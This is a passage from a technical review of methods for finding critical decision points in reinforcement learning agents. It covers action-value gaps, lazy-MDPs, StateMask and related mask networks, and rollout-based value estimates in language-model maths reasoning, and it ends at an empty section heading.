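Suppose state A has action values of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0, and state B has 0.96, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.48. In A, three actions are about equally good, and the fourth reduces the expected return to zero. In B, one action is best, and choosing any other halves the expected return.

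| Score | State A | State B | More important state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.96 | 0.48 | A |
| Best minus second-best | 0.01 | 0.48 | B |
| Best minus average | 0.245 | 0.36 | B |
| Variance, equal weights | 0.170 | 0.043 | A |

The action gap is small in A despite the trap, because the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. Subtracting the average understates the trap's importance, because a single fatal action among n equally likely ones contributes only 1/n of the loss it would cause, or about 6% with the 18 actions of Seaquest.

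Variance doesn't show whether a state has one bad action or one good action. If d is the difference in value between the good and bad actions, the variance over n actions is d²(n − 1)/n² in both cases. State A scores higher only because its d is about twice as large.

Entropy ranks B as more important than A. Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/0.1), a typical form for policies that learn to act randomly where they can. The policy's entropy is then 1.58 bits in A, the same as for a uniformly random choice among three actions, and 0.20 bits in B. Any threshold between these values would classify B as critical but not A, where the agent could lose everything.

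Choosing the worst action loses more in A, while choosing at random loses more on average in B.

The set of available actions also affects these measures. If A had ten more actions worth 0.95 each, the task would be no harder, but best minus average would fall from 0.245 to 0.077 and the variance from 0.170 to 0.060. Best minus worst would stay at 0.96, but Amir and Amir acknowledge that when there are many actions, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses a version of HIGHLIGHTS with the second-best action in place of the worst, and mentions actions that its agents ignored and that always had low values.

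### Tests on learners and on people

A score that finds the decisive states should help an agent learn, because the agent can avoid experimenting where a mistake would end the episode. Karino and colleagues tested this in a maze of 121 squares, divided by a column of cliffs with a single gap one square wide. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. During training, the researchers treated the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical and had the agent take its best-known action there 95% of the time. They let it explore more elsewhere to keep total exploration about the same.

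The variance was highest in the gap, as expected. The median agent learned the shortest path in 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for ordinary exploration, across 100 runs of each method. Since the two methods explored about equally often, the improvement must come from where they explored.

The method also raised scores in the Atari game Breakout. In one sequence, the states are critical while the paddle has to move towards the falling ball. A later frame isn't critical, because the agent will hit the ball whatever it does. People expect this pattern in Breakout, but marking a fixed 10% of states as critical always produces some critical states, even in a task where no single choice matters much.

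Amir and Amir tested whether seeing moments with large gaps between action values helps people judge agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. For each agent, the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selected five 40-step clips from 50 games, around the states with the largest gaps. Forty participants saw clips of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

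The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was clear only when participants compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips more consistently. A variant that avoids showing similar states was better than HIGHLIGHTS at helping participants tell the two weakest agents apart. Participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy well in either experiment.

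Huang and colleagues ran a comparable study with 60 people and two simulated drivers, one of which had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. Both crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640. Participants saw either ten critical states, ten random states, or a minute of driving for each driver. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse driver. They also reported trusting it less, but that difference was not significant.

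An earlier Pong experiment by the same team, with 72 participants, showed a limit of the approach. Participants lost trust when they saw the agent choose a wrong action in a critical state. They reacted much less when a critical state was missing from the set, even though this could mean that the agent didn't recognise a danger.

These experiments show that states with large gaps are informative about an agent's skill, but not that those states decided any particular game, because the experiments didn't test whether changing the agent's actions would change the result. For example, a clip of an agent escaping from a ghost shows that it can do so, whether or not the escape affected the final score.

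### Charging the agent for taking control

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) made the gap part of training by modifying the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task's states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The paper adds a "lazy" action, which lets a default policy choose the move, and subtracts a penalty η from the reward whenever the agent chooses for itself. An ordinary learning algorithm can then learn when to act as well as what to do.

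Let Q(s,a) be the value of choosing action a, after subtracting this step's penalty and all expected later ones. The lazy action is worth the average of Q over the default policy's choices, plus η, because the agent avoids this step's penalty. The agent should therefore take control only if

max Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a) under the default policy] > η

The left-hand side is the lazy-gap. If the values of states A and B already included the penalties, a random default would give a lazy-gap of 0.245 in A and 0.36 in B. At η = 0.3, the agent would take control in B but act randomly in A, even though a random action there is fatal one time in four. At η = 0.2, it would take control in both.

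The lazy-gap depends on the default policy. It would equal the action gap if the default always took the second-best action, and the difference between the highest and lowest action values if the default always took the worst.

In a test task called Rivers and Bridges, the agent must cross three rivers to reach a reward of 1, with a penalty of 100 for falling into the water. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges. The lazy-gap was zero everywhere except on the bridges, so the agent took control only there. This confirms that the method can find where a default policy is unsafe, but the test is easy because a perfect default leaves nothing to gain on land.

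In Key-Door-Treasure, a harder task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, which is the only source of reward. The default policy was random. As η rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control in fewer states, until it did so only in the passages between rooms and around the treasure.

Jacq and colleagues compared three scores in this task. The lazy-gap was high only where the agent picked up the key, went through a door or reached the treasure. The action gap marked every state on the best path about equally. The difference between the best and worst action values mostly tracked how close the agent was to the reward. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern in Pac-Man, where this difference was largest right next to food or, when the agent was hunting, close to a ghost.

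This is probably because a perfect agent can undo most mistakes in a maze. Stepping the wrong way and back wastes two steps, which at γ = 0.99 reduces the return by about 2% of the state's value. The state's value rises towards the treasure, so the gap between action values does too. Walking past the key reduces the return no more than any other wrong turn.

A lazy agent loses more by missing the key, because it may drift away under the random default, and coming back takes time and further penalties. The penalty may therefore explain more of the lazy-gap's success than the comparison with the average does. Without a penalty, best minus average would also be a small fraction of V(s) for a perfect agent and would also tend to grow near the treasure. Huang and colleagues' score has no penalty, so it may not share the lazy-gap's advantage in such a task.

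The penalty also changes how the agent behaves. In the earlier paddle example, the prompt agent had no critical frame, while the agent that waited until the last moment had eight. If the default policy is to stay put, lazy training favours waiting, because even slight discounting shrinks later penalties. Jacq and colleagues saw something similar in Breakout, where their agent took control only moments before it had to hit the ball. Lazy training therefore finds the steps at which a lazy agent has to act, which may not be the steps that mattered in the original agent's game.

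The Atari results show how few those steps can be. Jacq and colleagues tried six penalties on each of six games that are hard to explore, with a random default policy and three runs per setting. They compared the scores with those of a standard deep Q-network:

| Game | Share of steps under the agent's control | Share of the standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | under 10% | almost 100% |
| Zaxxon | under 30% | 80% |
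| Private Eye | 20% | over 100% |

In Frostbite, a lazy agent with a low penalty scored twice as much as the standard one, presumably because acting randomly at harmless steps helped it explore. These percentages are measured from a score of zero rather than from the score of random play, so they overstate what the controlled steps contributed if random moves alone earn points.

The penalty needs careful tuning. In a version of Key-Door-Treasure with a small distracting reward, an agent without a penalty collected that reward instead of reaching the treasure. With a penalty of η = 0.03, the agent learned to reach the treasure, but with η = 0.05 it never took control.

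### Values of actions the agent never takes

All of these scores require the value of at least one action that the agent would not normally choose. Q-learning corrects an action's value from experience of that action, and a trained agent rarely takes actions it doesn't prefer. An agent with four actions that picks a random one on 1% of steps tries each wrong action about once in 400 visits to a state. With 18 actions, it tries each about once in 1,800 visits.

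The estimate for a neglected action can therefore depend on its starting value. Torrey and Taylor gave their agents low starting values. In Mountain Car each action had its own set of weights, so an action that the agent never tried in some region would keep its low value there, making the gap between best and worst too large. High starting values would make the gap too small, because the agent would try each action until its estimate fell below that of the best one and then mostly stop, even if the action's true value was far lower. Their Pac-Man agents were less prone to these errors because all actions shared one set of weights, so experience with one action improved the estimates for the others.

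Random errors in value estimates also create gaps between equally good actions. Suppose a state has 18 equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Best minus worst then averages 0.36, best minus average 0.18, and the action gap 0.05. Errors inflate best minus worst the most because it uses the two most extreme estimates. Short time steps make these errors matter more by shrinking the true gaps.

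In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance score during training in a continuous version of the cliff maze. The reward was +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering a cliff. The gap between the cliffs was 0.3 units wide and each move covered 0.5 units, so moving up or down inside the gap always led into a cliff. They trained five deep Q-networks that reduced exploration on a fixed schedule and five that reduced it only when the average reward improved.

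With the fixed schedule, the variance score first singled out the gap and later stopped doing so, which the researchers call "unlearning" criticality. These agents still reached the goal as reliably as those on the adaptive schedule, where the gap kept its high score.

The true variance of the action values in the gap can't have collapsed, because a wrong move still ended the episode with −1 and a right one still led to a reward of nearly 10. But the published maps are normalised, so they show only how the gap's score compared with scores elsewhere. The network's estimates could also deteriorate without affecting play. Suppose the action values in the gap are 9 for right, 8.8 for left, and −1 for up and down, which gives a variance of about 24.5. If the network's estimates for up and down drift to 7, the variance falls to 0.9, but the agent still chooses right.

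A lack of experience with the fatal moves does not seem to explain the forgetting. Both groups visited the gap about 6,000 times per agent, and the fixed-schedule agents tried up and down more often than the adaptive agents, which mostly moved left and right. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues hypothesize that the adaptive agents gained more useful experience by staying longer in the critical region.

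Another possible explanation is that the agents forgot which moves were fatal. They trained on a store of their 50,000 most recent steps. Once an agent stops making fatal moves, the examples of them eventually drop out of the store, and nothing then keeps the estimated values of those moves low. A second experiment, with simulated highway driving, is consistent with this explanation. With the fixed schedule, the score fell in all four dangerous test scenes after exploration had declined, while rewards kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, it rose in three of the four. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why the adaptive agents in the maze remembered moves they had seldom made, and five runs per schedule are too few to be conclusive.

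In either case, good play is no evidence that the gaps are accurate, and weak play is a reason to doubt them. Participants in the first HIGHLIGHTS study clearly preferred the clips HIGHLIGHTS chose only for the best of the three agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the less-trained agents' inaccurate action values may have led the method to choose worse clips. A small gap can mean that the choice doesn't matter or that the agent hasn't yet learned that it matters, which is why Clouse could interpret the same formula as a measure of confidence.

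One partial remedy is to look one step ahead and calculate an action's value as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* does this, and Huang and colleagues mention it as an option for agents that learn only V. The agent doesn't need to have tried the action, but it does need a good estimate of the next state's value. For a fatal move, the next state is one the agent has learned to avoid. In the corridor, the value of waiting at s5 would depend on the network's estimate for the pit, which a perfect agent never visits. With a simulator, we can force the agent to wait at s5 and observe the return directly.

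## Measuring importance by replacing the agent's actions

Researchers can measure importance without a value function by replacing the agent's actions in a simulator and recording how the reward changes.

This method takes many trials, because an episode has hundreds of steps, measuring the effect of one replacement may take thousands of rollouts, and some replacements do harm only in combination. Researchers therefore replace many actions in the same episode and work out afterwards which replacements did harm, or they train a network to predict the harm.

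### A method from software testing

Programmers can look for a bug by running many tests and recording which lines of code each test executes. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are the most likely to contain the bug. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, applied this technique, known as fault localisation, to trained agents. They suspected that most of an agent's decisions are no better than a simple default, such as repeating the previous action.

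The method runs many games, replacing the agent's action with a default action in some states. When the agent reaches a new state, the method switches that state to the default action with a fixed probability, and the switch lasts for the rest of the game. Each game passes or fails a test, such as earning a minimum reward. A state ranks high if games tend to fail when the default action is used there. For example, if 90% of games fail when the default is used in a state and 40% fail otherwise, the agent's decision in that state probably matters. The replacements in other states are random, so their effects tend to average out over many games.

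To check the rankings, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, which use the agent's actions in the top-ranked states and the default everywhere else. In Pong, a pruned policy recovered 90% of the original reward by using the agent's actions in 21% of the states, which accounted for 42% of steps. With a random ranking, recovering the same share required using the agent's actions in 79% of the states, which accounted for 78% of steps.

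In many other games, a smaller share of the agent's actions could be replaced. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states were enough, but the agent spent 93% of its steps in them. In six of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90% of the original reward, partly because the method can't rank states that never came up in its test games. The researchers had already shrunk each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels so that states would repeat more often.

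The default action determines which states this method identifies as important. For the perfect agent in the corridor, repeating the previous action means going forward, so the default does no harm at s5 and the edge of the pit looks unimportant. If the default is to wait, the agent gets stuck forever in any state where the default replaces its usual action, so every state looks as dangerous as s5.

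Pouget and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak agent in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The two agents chose the same action 80% of the time in the 10% of states ranked most important, and differed mostly in lower-ranked ones. This suggests that agents learn to get the most important decisions right first, although two agents choosing at random between left and right would agree half the time.

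### Predicting the result of an episode

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to predict the final reward from a complete record of an episode. A recurrent network encodes the states and actions, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how similar data points are, relates steps and episodes to one another. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs for each step, and the weights serve as importance scores. After training on more than 20,000 episodes per game, the model predicted the winner correctly in over 99% of test episodes of Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots.

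A step can help predict the result without affecting it. In a lost round of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. By then the outcome was visible on the screen, and the decisive error may have come earlier. The main version of EDGE also uses the same weights for every episode, so it ranks positions in time, such as the 150th step, rather than situations in the game. A version with separate weights for each episode did slightly worse in tests.

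EDGE doesn't replace any actions to find its weights, but Guo and colleagues introduced a fidelity test that does. The test takes the steps that an explanation ranks highest and finds the longest unbroken run among them. It replays the recorded game up to the start of that run, makes the agent act randomly until the end of the run, and then lets the agent finish the game normally. With the sign that later papers use, so that higher is better, the score is

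fidelity = log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/L)

Here d is the change in the final reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode.

Dividing by the length of the run can produce odd results. Suppose that in a 200-step game, random actions over a 20-step run always turn a win into a loss. The run's score is log(1/0.1), or log 10. A single step where a random action changes the result only 5% of the time has the same score, because log(0.05/0.005) is also log 10.

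Luck can also raise the score. In a game with random events, replaying the second half can change the result even if the agent acts as it normally would. Since the score uses the absolute value of d, these changes don't cancel out. Subtracting the average change from replays with no replaced actions would correct for this.

Guo and colleagues also used EDGE to attack agents. From 2,000 games that an agent had won, they identified the 30 time steps that were most often critical, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps, and by 20 to 30 points when the other explanation methods did. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker, it fell by 35 points with EDGE and by 29 to 34 points with the other methods.

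The supplement to *EDGE* tests a much simpler score in Pong, the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. Disturbing the 30 steps with the highest scores lowered the win rate by 62 percentage points, nearly as much as the 65 for steps chosen by EDGE. With ten steps, the drop was 50 points for the simpler score and 62 for EDGE.

### How StateMask learns where actions don't matter

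StateMask treats finding unimportant steps as a separate reinforcement learning problem. Cheng and colleagues freeze the agent they want to explain and train a second network, the mask network. At each step, the mask network takes the state as input and either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. It is trained to replace actions without changing the agent's average total reward. A step's importance score is the probability that the trained mask network keeps the agent's action.

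If η is the expected discounted return from the start of the game, the objective is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

A mask network that never interferes would achieve a perfect result of zero. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues require the average rate of interference to stay above a minimum. In practice, they add a bonus to the training objective equal to a weight w times the probability of interfering.

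In the corridor, the mask network interferes with the perfect agent by making it wait. Interfering half the time in one ordinary state lowers the return by about 1%, while doing so at s5 lowers it by 50%. Training therefore strongly discourages the mask network from interfering at s5, even though the agent never makes a mistake there and its value function shows nothing unusual.

The absolute value makes training awkward because raising the masked agent's reward when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high could make it swing back and forth around the target, the original agent's reward. Cheng and colleagues limit each update so that the gap can't widen. If the original agent earns 0.8 and the masked agent earns 0.5, the masked agent's next result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, at most 0.3 from the target. They prove that their exact conditions guarantee this, but the working algorithm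 only approximates them.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The masked agent plays for a while, and the algorithm records the states, the mask network's choices and the rewards.
2. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each choice to interfere or not.
3. It updates the mask network with PPO to increase the masked agent's reward, and adds the bonus for interfering.
4. It adjusts a multiplier λ, which grows if the reward threatens to pass the upper limit. Once λ exceeds 1, the third step lowers the reward instead of raising it.

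To estimate the advantages, StateMask trains its own value function by TD learning. This function can serve as a baseline even if its values change little between consecutive states.

The bonus for interfering mattered less than the theory suggests. Cheng and colleagues set w to zero in five of their ten games, including StarCraft II. The mask network then received no bonus for interfering, but it could presumably still rank the steps, because training discourages interference at critical steps and has little effect on the rest. In Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, changing w barely affected the fidelity scores.

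### What happened when researchers disturbed the top-ranked steps

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask in ten environments, ranging from CartPole and tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II. The masked agents earned nearly as much reward as the originals. The average difference was 5.17%, and the largest was 14.98%, in DouDizhu.

StateMask tested the fidelity of explanations for 500 recorded games per agent, selecting the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps, and repeated everything with three random seeds. It compared its method with EDGE, the lazy-gap and the baseline that ranks steps by the level of V. Its method had the highest fidelity score in every game.

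They also forced random actions at the top-ranked 10% of steps and measured the change in the agent's win rate, which is easier to interpret than the fidelity score. The table shows this change in percentage points for six of the games.

| Game | Level of V | Lazy-gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.40 | −36.17 | −63.04 | −84.90 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −14.80 | −28.87 | −2.64 | −35.93 |
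| Connect 4 | −26.30 | −22.57 | −33.33 | −35.37 |
| Breakthrough | −18.00 | −18.90 | −6.53 | −88.73 |
| DouDizhu | −18.60 | −25.20 | −0.25 | −29.94 |
| StarCraft II | −77.33 | −72.00 | −70.00 | −83.00 |

StateMask did the most damage in all six, but its lead varied widely. In Breakthrough, a board game in which players race a piece to the far side, it did more than four times as much damage as any other method. In StarCraft II, the four methods' averages lie within 13 points of each other, and the standard deviations over the three runs range from 6 to 14 points. Disturbing 30% of the steps in StarCraft II lowered the win rate by 97 points with every method.

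The comparison lacks a baseline that picks steps at random. If the agent would lose about 70 points in StarCraft II when any 10% of its steps were disturbed, then most of the damage measured in that game is not evidence that any of the rankings is good.

The V-level baseline failed almost completely in Pong when 10% of the actions were replaced, probably because it selected steps where random actions can't do any harm. Each game in this test was a single round, so V should be highest after the agent has hit a winning shot, while the ball is flying past the opponent. Replacing 20% of the actions lowered the win rate by 7 points, and replacing 30% lowered it by 70, close to the lazy-gap's 63 and EDGE's 71. The larger selection reached further back in the round and probably included the agent's last hit.

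StateMask's scores look sensible. In Pong, the highest scores went to frames in which the ball approaches the agent's paddle. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won with an early attack, StateMask highlighted the first few steps, when the agent was putting up the buildings it needed. The final steps got low scores because the enemy's army was already gone and the agent's units attack automatically. A ranking by V would probably favour the end of the game instead.

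Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shootout in which different methods had marked the critical steps, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59% did. About 29% of the participants were experts on explaining reinforcement learning, and 20% had never heard of the field. The survey measured whether explanations seem plausible, and an incorrect explanation can still seem plausible.

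### Whether flat values explain the results

Cheng and colleagues use flat values to explain only the results in DouDizhu and StarCraft II. They preface this explanation with "We believe", and neither their paper nor its supplement measures how much values change between consecutive steps. They cite Jacq and colleagues for the claim that values are flat, but the main text of that paper doesn't measure this either.

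The coin-toss example from Pignatelli and colleagues showed that the V-level baseline can be a poor guide to importance even when values change sharply. The supplement to *EDGE* had already tested this baseline and found that it did badly, but gave two different reasons. A trained value function contains errors and, more importantly according to the supplement, it estimates the expected return from a state rather than the state's contribution to the result. Three of the four researchers behind EDGE later worked on StateMask.

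The lazy-gap tests the conjecture better. Adding the same number to every action value in a state doesn't change the lazy-gap, so it is unaffected by how little V changes over time. If these small changes in V were the main problem, the lazy-gap should do much better than the level of V and about as well as StateMask.

The results differ between the two games named in the conjecture. In DouDizhu, the lazy-gap closes 58% of the distance between the V-level baseline and StateMask when researchers disturb 10% of the steps, and nearly all of it at 20%. In StarCraft II, the lazy-gap does slightly worse than the level of V, although the results vary too much between runs to be sure of this ranking. It also does worse in Connect 4. Flat values therefore can't be the whole reason that value-based methods underperformed.

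The lazy-gap was also at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues calculated it for agents that had already been trained, without the penalty for taking control that probably made it more selective in the experiments by Jacq and colleagues. In at least four games, including Pong and Breakthrough, the agents had no action values, so the researchers had to approximate them, and errors in the approximations could hide small gaps. A broader version of the conjecture might therefore still be right, that value networks are too imprecise about small differences to rank steps well.

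The fidelity test also puts smooth scores at a disadvantage because it replaces the agent's actions throughout the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps. V usually changes gradually, so its top 10% of steps may form one long block. If replacing the actions at a few decisive steps is enough to lose the game, the other steps in the block lower the fidelity score without adding to the damage. A method that picks short, scattered bursts avoids this penalty, whether or not it is better at identifying the decisive steps.

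StateMask had another advantage, unrelated to value functions. It learns where random actions reduce the reward, and both the fidelity test and the attack measure the size of that reduction. Among the other methods, only the lazy-gap uses this comparison, which it approximates through estimated action values. The tests show that StateMask is good at predicting the effect of random actions. To find out whether its rankings hold more generally, researchers would have to replace the top-ranked actions with something else, such as the second-best action.

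They could also test the conjecture itself by giving the baselines more accurate values, calculated from many rollouts instead of by a network. If the V-level baseline still did badly, the value network's training would not be the cause.

### A simpler objective, and its blind spot

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, removed the absolute value from StateMask's objective. They assume that in every state, random actions are on average no better than the agent's own. Interfering then can't increase the expected reward, so the masked agent can never beat the original, and keeping the two rewards close is the same as making the masked agent's reward as high as possible. Standard PPO can do this without the multiplier λ. To prevent the mask network from never interfering, the researchers pay it a small bonus α each time it does:

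new reward = reward + α × (1 if the mask network interferes, otherwise 0)

This version took 16.8% less time to train on average and had fidelity scores comparable to StateMask's.

The assumption fails when an agent makes systematic mistakes. If an agent in the corridor always waits at s5, replacing its action there keeps it out of the pit. The simpler objective rewards the mask network for replacing that action every time, which gives the agent's one fatal mistake the lowest possible importance. StateMask's objective counts an unexpected improvement as a deviation, so it discourages the mask network from replacing the action.

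Cheng and colleagues had seen this problem when testing a nearly identical objective on weak agents in four games. The masked agents did better than the originals, and the explanations had poor fidelity. In Breakthrough, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask. This matters for *RICE* because it is designed to improve agents that have stopped learning before reaching their best performance.

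Even so, *RICE* provides evidence that doesn't depend on measuring the damage from random actions. It continues an agent's training from a mixture of normal starting states and critical states, with a bonus for exploring new situations. If the mask network finds useful states, training from them should work better than training from states picked at random. These are the average rewards:

| Task | Before further training | Random states | StateMask's states | RICE's states |
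|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 16.28 | 17.03 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.07 | −20.02 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.49 | 16.56 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,662 | 3,664 |

The choice of states clearly mattered in the first three tasks but made almost no difference in Hopper, where training from random states produced most of the improvement. The experiment didn't include states chosen by a value-based score, so it supports StateMask but doesn't show that value functions would have done worse.

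However, a critical state isn't always useful for training, because the agent may already choose the best action there and have nothing to learn. *RICE* suggests filtering out such states, for example by their TD errors.

### Several agents with masks

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the idea to groups of agents. Each agent plays in its own copy of the environment and has its own mask network. If the network's output for a state is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy, and otherwise it acts randomly. The agents share the states in which they acted randomly so that the others can explore elsewhere. Unlike StateMask, the method trains the agents and their mask networks at the same time.

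The main loss for the mask network is the squared difference between its average output and 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 in every state would bring this loss to zero without distinguishing between states. Any information about importance must come from the other parts of the objective, which reward high returns and faithful explanations.

Maliha and Hougen report that taking random actions at the critical steps reduced the reward in Pong by 15.1% when their method identified those steps, compared with 12.4% for StateMask and 10.5% for the level of V. The pattern was similar in Connect 4, DouDizhu and a highway driving task. But each method used a differently trained agent, so a larger drop could mean a more fragile agent rather than a better explanation.

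The paper's text describes the method's drop in reward as the smallest, but the table shows that it is the largest, which is the better result by the paper's own definition. Oddly, one measure of how far random actions shift the policy has exactly the same value in all four environments for each of the competing methods. These comparisons add little evidence for or against value-based scores.

### Costs and limits

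All these methods except EDGE need a simulator to find the important steps, and the fidelity test needs one that can return to a chosen point in a game. Researchers who trained their agent in a simulator can usually use it again, but taking random actions on a real road or power grid would be dangerous. The methods can also require a lot of computation. StateMask needed only 800 training steps for CartPole, but 20 million for each of the humanoid robots and 80 million for StarCraft II. Training the agent often produces a value function already, so using it requires no extra training.

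Random actions can be a poor baseline for judging how much the agent's own actions mattered. The humanoid in You-Shall-Not-Pass has 17 continuous controls, and setting them all at random does not produce another way of running. Replacing its actions this way mainly shows when the robot is easiest to knock over. The random actions may also leave the agent in a position it never encountered in training, in which case some of the lost reward reflects its inability to recover, not the importance of the original action.

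StateMask can also miss important steps whose effects cancel, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent makes a mistake early in a game and an excellent move later. Replacing the mistake with a random action would raise the agent's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on average, and replacing the later move would lower it by 10. If the mask network replaces both with random actions, the average reward stays the same, so it can label both steps unimportant. Effects in different games can also cancel, because the objective compares only average rewards.

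Interchangeable steps cause a different problem. In the earlier example where the paddle needs 8 frames of movement out of 20, the agent can waste any 12 frames and still reach the ball. A mask network could keep the agent's actions in the first 8 frames, the last 8 or some other set, and still preserve the reward. Two training runs could therefore highlight different frames of the same rally, and either set would be enough to save the point.

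## Finding the steps that matter in a language model's reasoning

A language model that writes out the solution to a maths problem makes thousands of small choices before anyone checks its answer. Researchers can measure the effects of these choices more easily than in most games, because they don't need a special simulator to return to an earlier state. They give the model the first part of its own response and let it continue. With enough of these continuations, called rollouts, they can estimate how the chance of success changes along a response and compare this with a value network's estimates. The most recent comparisons, from September and October 2026, show sharp jumps in the rollout values that mostly don't appear in the networks' estimates.

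### Text generation as reinforcement learning

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. A checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward before the end and no discounting. The value of an unfinished response is therefore the probability that the model will answer correctly.

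Appending a token has only one possible result, so Q(s,a) is the value of the longer text. Before the final token, where there is no reward, this gives

A(s,a) = V(s′) − V(s)

The luck term in Pan and Schölkopf's split is zero here, and an exact change in value equals the advantage of the chosen token. (Chance events return if the model uses a tool with unpredictable results or plays a game with random events.)

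Critical choices can show up as jumps in value because the model samples its tokens at random. Suppose the model solves a certain problem half the time, so the value starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1. If 4,000 tokens mattered equally, each would typically move the value up or down by about 0.008. If one token decided everything, the value would change by 0.5 at that token and nowhere else. A token that the model always gets right doesn't change the value, just as the pit didn't affect the values of the perfect agent in the corridor.

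### Value networks compared with rollouts

PPO usually trains a value network alongside the language model. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested such networks on two sets of maths problems, using language models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided each response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and ran 256 rollouts from each step to get nearly exact values. Most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all.

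For the larger model on competition problems, the researchers counted the value network's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the rollout value. The network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often gave high values to nearly hopeless states and low values to promising ones. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing. Yet the networks explained 70% to 90% of the variance in their targets, which normally indicates good training. A network can evidently fit its targets well overall without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

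VinePPO replaces the value network with nine rollouts from each step. These estimates were within 0.05 of the reference value 70% to 90% of the time, so most states must already have been close to certain success or failure. Nine rollouts can't estimate a value of 0.5 that accurately, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Training rounds took up to five times as long as with PPO, but the smaller model still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the larger one in two-thirds.

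A value network's estimates can also change when the chance of success hasn't. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write long solutions, but its responses became shorter and its scores fell. They blamed two common practices, one of which was initialising the value network from a reward model. The reward model had learned to score only complete responses, and it gave lower scores to earlier positions. The value estimates therefore rose along a response even if it had become no more likely to succeed, which gave early tokens too much credit and encouraged short responses.

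The other practice was to rely heavily on bootstrapping. A parameter λ controls how much PPO's value targets depend on the actual outcome. At λ = 1, the target is the outcome itself, as in direct fitting. Below 1, the influence of the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ with each token back from the end. At the usual setting of 0.95, 0.6% of that influence remains 100 tokens from the end, and practically none remains 1,000 tokens from the end.

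Their modified method, VC-PPO, first trains the value network on responses from a frozen model. It then uses λ = 1 for the value network and a slightly lower λ for the policy. With responses limited to 8,000 tokens of context, the score on AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 5.6% under PPO to 41.9%. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the new values with rollouts, so the higher score doesn't establish that the network could find decisive steps. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that VC-PPO's lead over methods without a value network almost disappeared during training. Their value models, which generate text to reach an estimate, had much lower errors than standard ones at every size they tested.

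A simple alternative to a value network is to give every state the model's average score on the problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, tested both at about 5,000 points in responses to 1,000 maths problems, using 20 rollouts from each point as the reference. The average score had a mean absolute error of 0.164. A value network's error was 0.161 to 0.169 on problems it hadn't seen and 0.152 to 0.158 on problems it had trained on. Its estimates were nearly identical to the average scores, so it had learned how hard each problem was but little about how each response was going.

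Some of this error comes from the reference, because the average of 20 rollouts has a standard error of 0.11 when the true value is 0.5. But the network's estimates could have been more accurate, since Numca, which averages the results of responses containing the same numbers so far, reduced the error to 0.136. Numca had no advantage on science questions, where useful intermediate numbers are rare.

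### Flat estimates and wrong directions

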